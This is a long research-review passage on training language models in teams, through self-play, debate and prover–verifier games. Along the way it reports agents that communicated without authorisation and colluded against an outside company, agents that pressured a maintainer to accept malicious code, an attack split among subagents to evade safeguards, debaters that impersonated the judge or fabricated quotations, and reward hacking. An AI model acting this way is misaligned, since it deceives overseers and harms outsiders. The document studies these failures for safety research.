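A more serious objection is that agents that learn to help one another might come to favour their teammates at everyone else's expense.

Hendrycks's warning about viciousness towards outsiders concerned rival groups. Training like K2.5's includes no rival group, so it doesn't reward hostility. A reward based only on the task doesn't protect outsiders either, but the same is true when a developer trains a single agent. Team training could add a general readiness to trust and assist other agents, even when the developer wants each of them to work independently.

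OpenAI believes that some of the unauthorised communication between its agents generalised from multi-agent training. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the July incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

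OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not ruled out a simpler one. Agents can earn higher rewards by passing each other answers, so they might have learned to do it without first being trained to work together. Comparing the model with one trained without the collaboration tool would help distinguish the two explanations. If OpenAI is right, a habit learned in some episodes spread to others where it was unwanted, which is relevant to the later question of how small a share of episodes can shape a model.

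The agents' conduct in the incident is harder to interpret. Some stopped pursuing their own tasks and began looking for things that might help the group, which resembles loyalty. Another had misgivings about harming an outside company but dropped them when a fellow agent told it to go ahead, which looks more like gullibility. An agent that accepts instructions from any other agent could just as easily be turned against its own team. Other agents refused to take part or objected to particular plans, so their training had not made them uniformly loyal to the group. OpenAI also regards cheating to pass the assigned tests as a primary cause of the incident, and agents cheat on tests when working alone too.

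Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation) discusses the July incident and two others. In one, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In the other, a hacking group divided an attack among subagents to get past a model's safeguards. Anderson argues that safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups. The hacking case supports this, but it involved no loyalty between agents, since people planned the attack and split up the work. The Anthropic case is closer to collusion against an outsider, but it is evidence of how the agents behaved in use, and we can't tell from it whether Anthropic had trained them as a team.

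Agents trained with shared rewards may still treat outsiders badly. But the failings OpenAI describes are mostly misplaced trust and unwanted help, rather than the bluffing and domination that opposed rewards might encourage. Reducing competition in training would not remove the failings OpenAI describes.

Developers may be able to train models directly to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their task when they meet persuasive peers. OpenAI says it is building reinforcement-learning environments for both. In related academic work, Stengel-Eskin's *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills* describes games between a speaker and a listener that teach models to express appropriate confidence, to accept good persuasion while resisting bad, and to explain their reasoning honestly. Games between smaller models often supply the training for larger ones.

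This remedy could itself introduce some competition. A model can't learn to resist a bad influence unless something in the environment exerts one. If that influence comes from a fixed script, the training involves no competition. If it comes from an agent that the developer also trains and rewards for leading the model astray, the two have opposed rewards and each will adapt to the other. OpenAI's description of its new environments is compatible with either design.

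### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI says that agents work together in "some fraction" of training, and the size of that fraction is the most important missing figure. The company also has not published the exact size of the teams or said whether one team ever trains against another. Moonshot's account of PARL gives the form of the reward but not the values of λ₁ and λ₂, and it describes the kinds of task but not what share of reinforcement learning they made up. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* concludes that the public material is enough to identify Moonshot's general approach but not to reproduce it.

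Even if companies published the share of computing power they devote to team training, two companies with the same share could give their models very different amounts of practice at dealing with other agents. This is because agents can generate a lot of text that doesn't directly affect the model's weights. Suppose an orchestrator writes 5,000 tokens in an episode and 20 frozen subagents write 10,000 each. Under Moonshot's method, only the orchestrator's 5,000 of the 205,000 tokens, or about 2.4%, contribute to the update. If a developer updated every agent instead, all 205,000 could contribute.

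## Self-play between language models

A model in Moonshot's teams works with earlier versions of itself, whereas in the older and better-known kind of self-play, copies of a model compete against each other.

Self-play is appealing because the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the challenge grows as the learner improves, without anyone designing harder tasks. Researchers call this an automatic curriculum. *TerraZero* (2026) applies self-play to simulated driving and credits it with breakthroughs in Go, the video game Dota and simulated locomotion.

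### From Go to a theory of intelligence

In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, OpenAI's Noam Brown describes three steps in the development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo first learned from human games, which made it strong but not superhuman. Searching through possible continuations before each move made it much stronger. Finally, it played against itself and learned from the results, which took it far beyond human ability. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned without human games.

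Search and self-play reinforce each other in these programs. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, describe the method, which works roughly like this:

1. A neural network takes a board position, suggests moves and estimates which side is winning.
2. The program explores continuations, spending most of its effort on the promising ones. The move it then chooses is usually better than the network's first suggestion.
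3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the result of the game. The improved network then guides the next round of search.

By 2019, some researchers thought that a similar process might drive the growth of general intelligence. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) argued that a learner on its own eventually runs out of things to learn. It gave the example of a solitary game on a 19 × 19 grid in which the player surrounds as much territory as possible with black stones. Once a learner finds the best solution, which is to line the edge of the grid, it has nothing left to discover. With a second player placing white stones, the game becomes something like Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

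Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind used the word "autocurriculum" for the stream of new challenges that agents create for one another. Their hypothesis covered cooperation as well as competition, and they claimed only that the challenges may become steadily more complex under certain conditions.

The best-known demonstration of this idea is an OpenAI experiment in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable objects (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and the hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach. The agents received no reward for using tools, but each side learned to use them because the other had made its old strategy fail.

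Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game, such as how to navigate or keep track of hidden objects. On several tests, agents with hide-and-seek experience learned faster or scored higher than agents without it, but the differences were "not drastic". This was the weak point in the case for competition as a route to general intelligence, because self-play could make agents extremely good at a game, but there was much less evidence that the skill carried over to other tasks.

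### Why self-play works in two-player zero-sum games

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show why. Suppose that a win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and that a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Its average score depends on what the opponent plays:

- against rock: p − s
- against paper: s − r
- against scissors: r − p

The three scores add up to zero, so if one is positive, another must be negative, and an opponent can choose the move that produces the negative score. A player that chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.25 points a round to an opponent that always plays paper. A player can avoid having a weakness only by making all three scores zero, which requires playing each move a third of the time.

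In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy, the one with the best worst case, is to play each move at random a third of the time. Self-play tends towards this strategy because the opponent learns to exploit any departure from it. If one copy plays rock too often, the other learns to play more paper, which makes scissors more attractive, and so on. In the simplest forms of self-play, the latest strategy can keep cycling like this, and only the average over many rounds settles at a third each. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar dealt with such cycles by training against a league of opponents.

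In a two-player zero-sum game, a player using a minimax strategy will not lose on average to any opponent, as long as the two sides of the game are equal or the players alternate sides. A player can therefore prepare for opponents it has never met by practicing only against a copy of itself.

A strategy with this guarantee may win less than it could. Against someone who always plays rock, the minimax player breaks even, while a player that noticed the habit would win every round. Brown, who built the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker, says that a minimax strategy still beats people because they make enough mistakes against it. But it takes less money from weak players than a human expert would.

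### Where the guarantee stops

Many other games have several good solutions, and players do well only if they settle on the same one. The models fine-tuned on American and Indian driving rules blocked an ambulance because they had settled on different solutions. Two copies of a driving program that practise together will soon agree on a side of the road, but nothing in their training ensures that it is the side everyone else uses. The program could avoid every collision with its copies and still crash into other drivers.

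Brown ran into a related problem with Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game in which alliances matter. He first looked for an unbeatable strategy, as he had in poker, but this did not work well. A good player has to understand the others and adapt to them. He says that not adapting is like speaking English at a table where everyone else is speaking French.

His argument about language models starts by comparing them to AlphaGo. Pretraining on internet text corresponds to learning from human games, and the long reasoning of recent models corresponds to search. In 2025, he said that language models did not yet have anything like the third step, self-play, and that many people saw this as the next and perhaps last step needed for superintelligence. He thought it would be much harder than that.

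His example is mathematics. Suppose one model earns a reward for setting problems that a second model cannot solve. This is a two-player zero-sum game, but the first model can win it by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers. That problem is very hard for a language model working without tools, and practising it would teach the second model little of value. Self-play will produce a strong player of whatever game the developer sets up, but it doesn't show whether the game teaches anything useful.

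Brown nonetheless suggested that billions of AI systems cooperating and competing over a long period might produce far more than today's systems can. He compared current systems to cavemen, who had the same brains as modern people but lacked thousands of years of accumulated civilisation. When Latent Space asked how his team was pursuing this idea, he declined to give details but said its approach was very different from earlier multi-agent research.

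### Self-driving as a counter-example

Driving is not a zero-sum game, since two cars can both arrive safely or both crash. Yet researchers at Apple trained a driving program through self-play alone, without recordings of human drivers. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University, who worked on the project, says in Interconnects' *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving* that about eight people spent a year and a half on it. Every car in their simulator, Gigaflow, used the same neural network. A car received a large reward for reaching its destination, smaller rewards for habits such as staying in its lane, and a penalty for a collision.

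The developers varied the strength of these rewards from car to car. Some cars had a strong incentive to stay in the correct lane, while others would speed down the wrong side of a highway. This gave the program practice with many kinds of driver, although all of them were copies of itself. In the first hours of training, the cars mostly crashed into each other. The wrecks stayed where they were, so the cars still moving learned to drive around obstacles.

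*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the work with different software, reports that the original program drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The new models did not reach that level. Vinitsky also cautions that the original test took place entirely in simulation, where it is hard to measure how human-like the driving is. The program also did not have to interpret camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained one program on exact positions and had a second program learn from it using images. The resulting skills carried over to benchmarks built from real-world observations.

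Gigaflow shows that self-play can produce useful skills outside zero-sum games, but it had two advantages that Brown's mathematics example lacks. Reaching a destination without crashing is worthwhile whatever the other cars do, so the program could not succeed by making the task pointless. The developers also wrote some human conventions into the rewards. As Vinitsky says, no amount of self-play would lead a car to discover that it should stop at a red sign. Copies could still agree on private conventions, however. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and adds a reward for driving as a person would.

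### Language models playing against themselves

The most direct way to bring self-play to language models is to have them play games in text. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with three two-player zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker), and a negotiation over resources. One model played both sides, with a different prompt for each. The winner received +1 and the loser −1, and training updated the model on both players' moves.

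Using one model for both sides creates a technical problem. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play than a win from the other. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the results for each role in each game, and score a player by how much it beats that average:

A = R − b

Here R is the result of the game and b is the running average result for that role. If the first player averages +0.4, a win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

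With the correction, playing games made models better at mathematics and science questions that they had not seen in training. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight tests. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reasoning methods that are useful in both games and tests, such as working through a problem case by case. They used another model to classify the reasoning, and it identified this method in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions late in training.

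Two comparisons suggest that the changing opponent mattered. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average only to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent, a small Google model, also helped less than self-play. The learner's win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its progress on the reasoning tests levelled off once it had found weaknesses in the opponent to exploit. In self-play the win rate stayed close to 50%, as it should when both players improve together.

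The benefit was much smaller for models that already had more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4. Part of the base models' large gain may therefore have come from learning to use abilities they already had, which other kinds of reinforcement learning can also teach. Frontier models get a lot of such training, so the smaller figures are the better guide to what they might gain.

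Three games are also very few. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) used language models to write 26 more. One model designs a game and another programs it, but neither can change the code that assigns rewards. A model from a different family then programs the same game independently, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results.

GameSmith trains a model in two stages. The model first imitates a larger one, Qwen3-32B, playing the games against itself, and then plays against its own copy with reinforcement learning. The average scores on 13 reasoning tests were:

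| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, which accounted for 17.0 of the 19.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base. Imitation puts no competitive pressure on the smaller model, which receives no reward for winning, and the larger model does not learn from the games. The larger model's reasoning did not need to come from games. When Li and colleagues had the smaller model imitate the same amount of reasoning about logic, mathematics and spatial puzzles, it reached 60.8. Mistral's model scored 5.8 points higher after imitating reasoning about these ordinary problems than after imitating reasoning about games. The self-play stage, where the model does compete, added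 0.3 to 2.8 points.

SPIRAL trains models on three games. Tic-tac-toe leaves no room for deception, but poker rewards bluffing, and each side in the negotiation game has private information about how much it values the resources. After training on all three, Qwen3-4B-Base won 84.0% of its matches against a Google model in a new game called Truth and Deception, up from 49.6%. But a version of the model with ordinary instruction training and no self-play won 75.5%, so general competence probably explains much of the improvement. Winning a deception game also doesn't show that a model tends to deceive users.

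*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used a game that rewards manipulation more directly. In Competitive Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it during a conversation, while the defender tries to guess the word before saying it by accident. The attacker has to steer the conversation without arousing suspicion, and gets +1 for succeeding while the defender gets −1. The models learned from matches recorded beforehand, so the opponent could not respond to what they learned. The training method partly makes up for this with a term that estimates how the opponent would change. Training on this game and a cooperative one improved the models' performance in other strategic games.

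Molfetta and colleagues train separate neural networks to play board games against themselves, turn the records of the networks' searches into written explanations, and train a language model on those explanations. The language model does not compete itself. This training raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 24.1% to 36.6%. The language model does learn board-game skills that the networks developed through competition, but these games offer no practice in lying.

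### Proposers and solvers

In proposer–solver training, one role invents tasks and the other attempts them. This is attractive mainly because it could supply tasks without human labour. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), a later project by some of the SPIRAL researchers, cites reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. A model that could write its own environments might replace some of the human work of building them.

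In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried a version close to the one Brown had warned about. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, acts as both a Challenger that writes instructions and a Solver that follows them. A separate reward model grades the Solver's answers. The Challenger's reward is the negative of the Solver's average grade, so it rises when the Solver does worse.

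The instructions did become harder. After 500 rounds of training, the Challenger asked in one example how Montessori schools handle projects. After 1,000, it asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a scuba tank holding 12 litres of air. The second request is harder, but it isn't obviously better practice. In some runs the game decayed into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". The Solver also learned to exploit one reward model that gave high grades to answers written in Python. It began to answer most instructions in Python, whatever they asked for.

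Kuba and colleagues addressed this problem by making the game less competitive. They gave both roles a second grade for the quality of the whole exchange, including whether the instruction was clear and the answer useful. The game was then no longer zero-sum, and training could continue more or less indefinitely. The final model beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons, compared with 40.1% without the quality grade and 40.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions. By that measure, self-play roughly matched training on human-provided data.

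*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen application team, keeps the opposed rewards and adds a check on the questions. A proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, and searches for facts from which to build a difficult question. A solver then tries to find the answer with a search engine. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

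A proposer could earn the full reward by writing questions with no correct answer. To prevent this, the system first gives the solver every document the proposer found and discards the question if the solver still can't answer it. Proposers got around this check. For example, a proposer that had read five biographies could ask who was born earliest, which is easy for a solver given the same biographies but practically impossible for one searching the whole collection. Adding four unrelated documents to the check made such questions less effective and improved the results.

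Training both roles worked better than training either alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 41.5% on seven question-answering tests before training. It reached 44.2% when only the solver learned, 41.7% when only the proposer did, and 49.5% when both did. With a fixed proposer, the solver soon answered about 90% of the questions correctly and had little left to learn. The largest model in the experiment, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, improved from 55.1% to 58.5%. *SearchMaster* (2026) criticises the method for depending on a fixed list of answers, and points out that a solver's success rate is a crude measure of whether a question requires real searching.

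SPADE changes what the proposer earns. Its designer role writes a complete environment as a computer program, such as a puzzle game or a set of simulated office tools, along with a hint. An agent then attempts the task both with and without the hint. Part of the designer's reward is the difference between the two average scores:

designer's reward = score with hint − score without hint

The reward gives a weight of 0.6 to difficulty and 0.4 to the hint. The difficulty part is highest when the agent succeeds between 40% and 60% of the time. A task earns nothing if the agent has already mastered it, or if it is impossible, because then the hint doesn't help. Asking for a 30-digit multiplication would earn little unless a short hint made it manageable.

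This training raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, from 50.2% to 58.3% on eight reasoning tests. Training on 400 environments built by people raised it to 53.0%, as did training on a fixed set written by GPT-5.5. A designer that keeps learning seems to have an advantage, but the comparison with GPT-5.5 also changes who writes the tasks and whether the designer can draw on its earlier ones.

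In the full system, the designer reads documents from a large collection of human writing before it creates an environment. When Liu and colleagues removed these documents, the designer produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. In another test, they stopped training the designer and removed its memory of earlier environments, and the agent's average fell to 40.5%, well below where it had started. A model can therefore get worse by practising on its own tasks, and current methods still rely on human text to keep those tasks varied.

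### How much of this is competition?

Every method in the table below has two interacting roles and updates a general-purpose language model, though a small one. The methods differ on the other three conditions for the kind of competitive pressure that could teach social vices:

| Training | Opposed rewards | Opponent adapts | Room for social strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Yes | Yes | No |
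| Kuhn poker and negotiation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competitive Taboo | Yes | Only by estimate | Yes |
| Search Self-Play | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| SPADE | Partly | Yes | Very little |

The proposer in Search Self-Play is the solver's opponent as far as its reward goes. If the solver's success rate rises from 20% to 50%, the proposer's reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5. But the two never converse, make promises or meet again within an episode. The proposer can act against the solver only by writing a misleading question, and the check removes many of those.

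SPADE's designer barely competes with the agent. If the agent's success rate rises from 20% to 50%, the difficulty part of the designer's reward goes up, so both roles benefit. If the rate then rises to 90%, the designer loses reward but can regain it by writing a harder task. Some opposition remains because the hint part of the reward shrinks when the agent learns to do without the hint. Liu and colleagues call the result "constrained competitive dynamics".

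Competition also caused practical problems for proposers. Meta's Challenger drifted into producing nonsense until it shared a reward with the Solver, and the Qwen team needed a cooperative check to keep its proposer's questions answerable. Developers who use proposer–solver training to get useful tasks therefore have a reason to limit the opposition between the roles. This reason doesn't apply to competitive games, because the rules decide who wins and the game stays playable no matter how hard the players compete.

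These methods can still teach reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The proposer that asked about the earliest-born person passed a check without serving its purpose, and Meta's Solver did the same with its answers in Python. Reward hacking doesn't require a rival, and it is also a serious problem in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Scale and use in frontier models

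Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, remarked in October 2025 that language models had no equivalent of self-play. Taken literally, this was wrong, because SPIRAL had already trained language models on competitive games and Meta had published Language Self-Play that September. But if Karpathy meant that self-play had not given language models anything like AlphaZero's leap beyond human ability in Go, he was right, and later work with more games, larger models and more complicated tasks has not changed that. Self-play in these experiments improved test scores by a few points, or by more in models that had little earlier training.

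The experiments are also small by the standards of frontier training. The largest of these models to train on a competitive game was Qwen3-14B, which played Taboo. SPIRAL used eight Nvidia H100 processors for 400 training steps of 128 samples each. The largest model in proposer–solver training was Qwen2.5-32B, which trained for at most 200 steps. SPADE trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is nearly as large, for 400 rounds. It used a new set of 24 environments every four rounds, with 80 attempts at each environment, for a total of about 190,000 attempts. Kimi K2.5, by comparison, has about 30 times as many parameters as the largest of these models.

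It isn't clear whether the benefits would grow with model size. SPADE improved its 30-billion-parameter model by 8.1 points, compared with 5.7 for the 8-billion version and 5.2 for the 4-billion version. The pattern was closer to the reverse with Search Self-Play, where the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model gained 8.0 points, the middle one 2.1 and the largest 3.4.

No public evidence shows that a released frontier model was trained with either form of self-play. Companies that build such models have studied the methods. Meta and Alibaba ran two of the experiments, and researchers at LIGHTSPEED, a game studio owned by Tencent, worked on GameSmith. But their published results are for small or older open models. Brown said in 2025 that OpenAI follows academic research and tries to reproduce the interesting results in-house, but that many of them fail at larger scale or don't replicate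 at all.

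## Debate, verifiers and trained attackers

Some researchers give a model an opponent to make it more truthful or harder to fool. In debate, two models argue before a judge. In prover–verifier training, one model writes solutions while another learns to check them. In attacker–defender training, one model learns to provoke failures while another learns to resist them. Published work on debate and prover–verifier training consists of experiments, but OpenAI has trained released frontier models on attacks written by a model that learned through self-play.

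### Why honesty is supposed to win a debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It works like this:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the debate and decides who won.
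5. Each agent's reward is its chance of winning, which makes the game zero-sum.

After training, the model can simply answer questions, with no debate.

The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Suppose Alice says there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but can ask Alice how many are in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to 80,000, at least one is wrong, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice must then split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, Alice and Bob disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Alice does best by giving the right total from the start.

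Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks could settle even questions such as who should win a game of Go with a limited number of moves. But perfect play might require an impossible amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses part of this problem. If the judge accepts the first debater's claim with probability p, that debater earns p and the other earns 1 − p. For questions with a suitable debate procedure, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward, even with only a realistic amount of computing.

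Irving and colleagues also stressed that their game does not force either agent to lie. The agents choose their own positions, so both can defend the truth, and neither earns a reward specifically for fooling the judge. Later experiments often dropped this feature.

### What debate does for a judge

The best-known early test of debate with language models, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), did not train the debaters. Two models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story but could see quotations that software had checked. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. When a single adviser argued for one answer, a setup researchers call consultancy, model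 judges were right 54% of the time and human judges 78%.

Some of that gain came from the quotations. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In the paper's own tests, on coding problems and logic puzzles, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate helped the judge in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

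Debate may help human judges more than AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, using debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Reading a debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The AI results matter for training because reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge will usually be a model.

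### Training models by debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success in training debaters through self-play to make a judge more accurate. Their debaters had to argue for a wrong answer half the time.

The strongest result so far comes from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. One copy, Alice, writes a solution, and another, Bob, criticises it. A weaker model with frozen weights then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. About half of each training batch trains the model to play Alice and half to play Bob, and both halves update the same weights.

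Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone and with training on a verifiable reward. The best accuracy that each method reached on new problems was:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Verifiable reward | 77.3% |

The gain of about two points is modest and matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She inserted comments into her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob, and late in training she did this almost every time. With a critic present, these tricks did not become common and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy from falling is valuable.

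Opposed rewards alone did not produce this benefit. Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two finished solutions, with no critic to point out errors, and rewarded the one it preferred, much as ArenaRL does with travel plans. The model learned to fool the judge even faster than it did without a rival.

Other experiments went less well. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested a more elaborate protocol on questions about long texts. Its rewards closely matched the theory, but the agents consistently ended up exploiting the judge's weaknesses or saying nothing informative.

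It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training without changing any weights by generating many solutions and critiques and keeping those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic usually improved the chosen solutions, but selecting for stronger critiques added almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary runs, in which frozen critics did no better than no critic. Those runs used actual training, which can teach a model tricks that work across many questions, whereas Arcadia's method selects among answers to one question at a time. If Arcadia is right, developers could get most of debate's benefit from a fixed critic.

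None of these experiments was reported as part of a released model's training. DeepMind's experiment comes closest in the size and type of model it used. Its researchers expect AI judges to become more important in frontier training, but they do not report using debate to make a Gemini product.

### Truth or persuasion

Because a judge can reward only what persuades it, debate favours honesty only if the truth is more persuasive than a lie when an opponent can object. Khan and colleagues found some evidence that it is. More persuasive debaters gained more from defending the correct answer, and the judge got the answer right more often. When a single adviser argued without an opponent, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

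But those debaters had not trained against the judge over many rounds. Kenton and colleagues' critic, Bob, had, and it found other ways to win. Early in training, Bob often admitted that Alice was right, but by the end it rarely did. In some runs Bob was instructed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but it learned the same adversarial habits because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solutions. Against a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, it responded with capital letters and accusations.

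Bob's critiques also had a word limit of at most 150 words. Without a limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But some real errors take more words to explain than the limit allows.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend the method in a blog post with the same title as the paper. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. Bob may lie, but the procedure still works if his attacks make Alice's first answers more reliable, because the developer keeps only those answers. They count his shouting as a failure, though, because it looks like an attempt to manipulate the judge.

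This defence works for the text a user sees, but Alice and Bob are the same model, so even if a developer discards Bob's critiques after training, the weights that produced them remain in the released model. Debate could therefore make a model more honest when it solves a problem and less honest when it criticises others' work. Alice did not adopt Bob's bluffing in her mathematics, which is encouraging. However, Kenton and colleagues did not test whether the trained model had become more deceptive elsewhere, and they leave the connection between debate and deception to future work. Training Bob as a separate model would keep his habits out of the released one, but would double the memory needed.

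Persuasive tricks may also spread more easily than mathematical skill. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than verifiable rewards did. They think this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical methods are more specific. They warn that even a few training prompts that allow such tricks might have a large effect.

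Developers could reward the critic for being right instead of for winning. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic, Bob, for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so well. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. Rewarding the critic this way also removes the competition that part of the theoretical case for debate depends on. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, because models could otherwise collude to deceive the judge.

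### Provers, verifiers and critics

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes prover–verifier games as a way to obtain solutions that others can check. A powerful prover writes solutions, a weaker verifier judges them, and both learn. In a 2024 version by Kirchner and colleagues, which used models from the GPT-4 family, the prover has two roles. A "helpful" prover gets more reward when it convinces the verifier of a correct solution, and a "sneaky" prover when it convinces the verifier of a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Over many rounds, the sneaky prover exposes errors that the verifier misses, and the helpful prover learns to write solutions that a weaker model can follow.

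Only some of these roles are opponents:

| Role | Earns more when | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover | The verifier accepts a correct solution | None |
| Sneaky prover | The verifier accepts a wrong solution | The verifier |
| Verifier | Its verdict is correct | The sneaky prover |
| Critic in DeepMind's debate | The judge rejects the solution, right or wrong | The solver |

The sneaky prover learns to deceive as it trains the verifier to catch deception. This behavior could reach users only if the sneaky prover shares weights with the model the developer releases.

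The training can also make the helpful prover less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports a reproduction in which its accuracy began to fall after some training, as in the original experiment. A version that used a separate model to solve the problems avoided the decline. In the fourth round of the reproduction, the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores from the verifier, and the researchers stopped the run.

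Developers can get much of what they want from a verifier without an adversary. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a model that solves problems and then learns to judge whether its solutions are correct, with rewards based on an answer key. Training only on checking also made it better at solving. The solver loses nothing when the checker is right, so the two don't compete. Nor does a model compete with another when it looks for faults in the other's proof or code, as long as its reward depends on finding real faults. As Elasky and colleagues note, model-written critiques have helped people find mistakes in code and summaries, though the critics sometimes invent problems. If a developer rewarded a critic for every objection that a reader accepted, real or not, the critic and the writer would become opponents.

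These experiments are also research on methods and do not document how a released model was trained. A company could do large-scale training of its main model as a checker without adding any competitive pressure.

### Attackers and defenders

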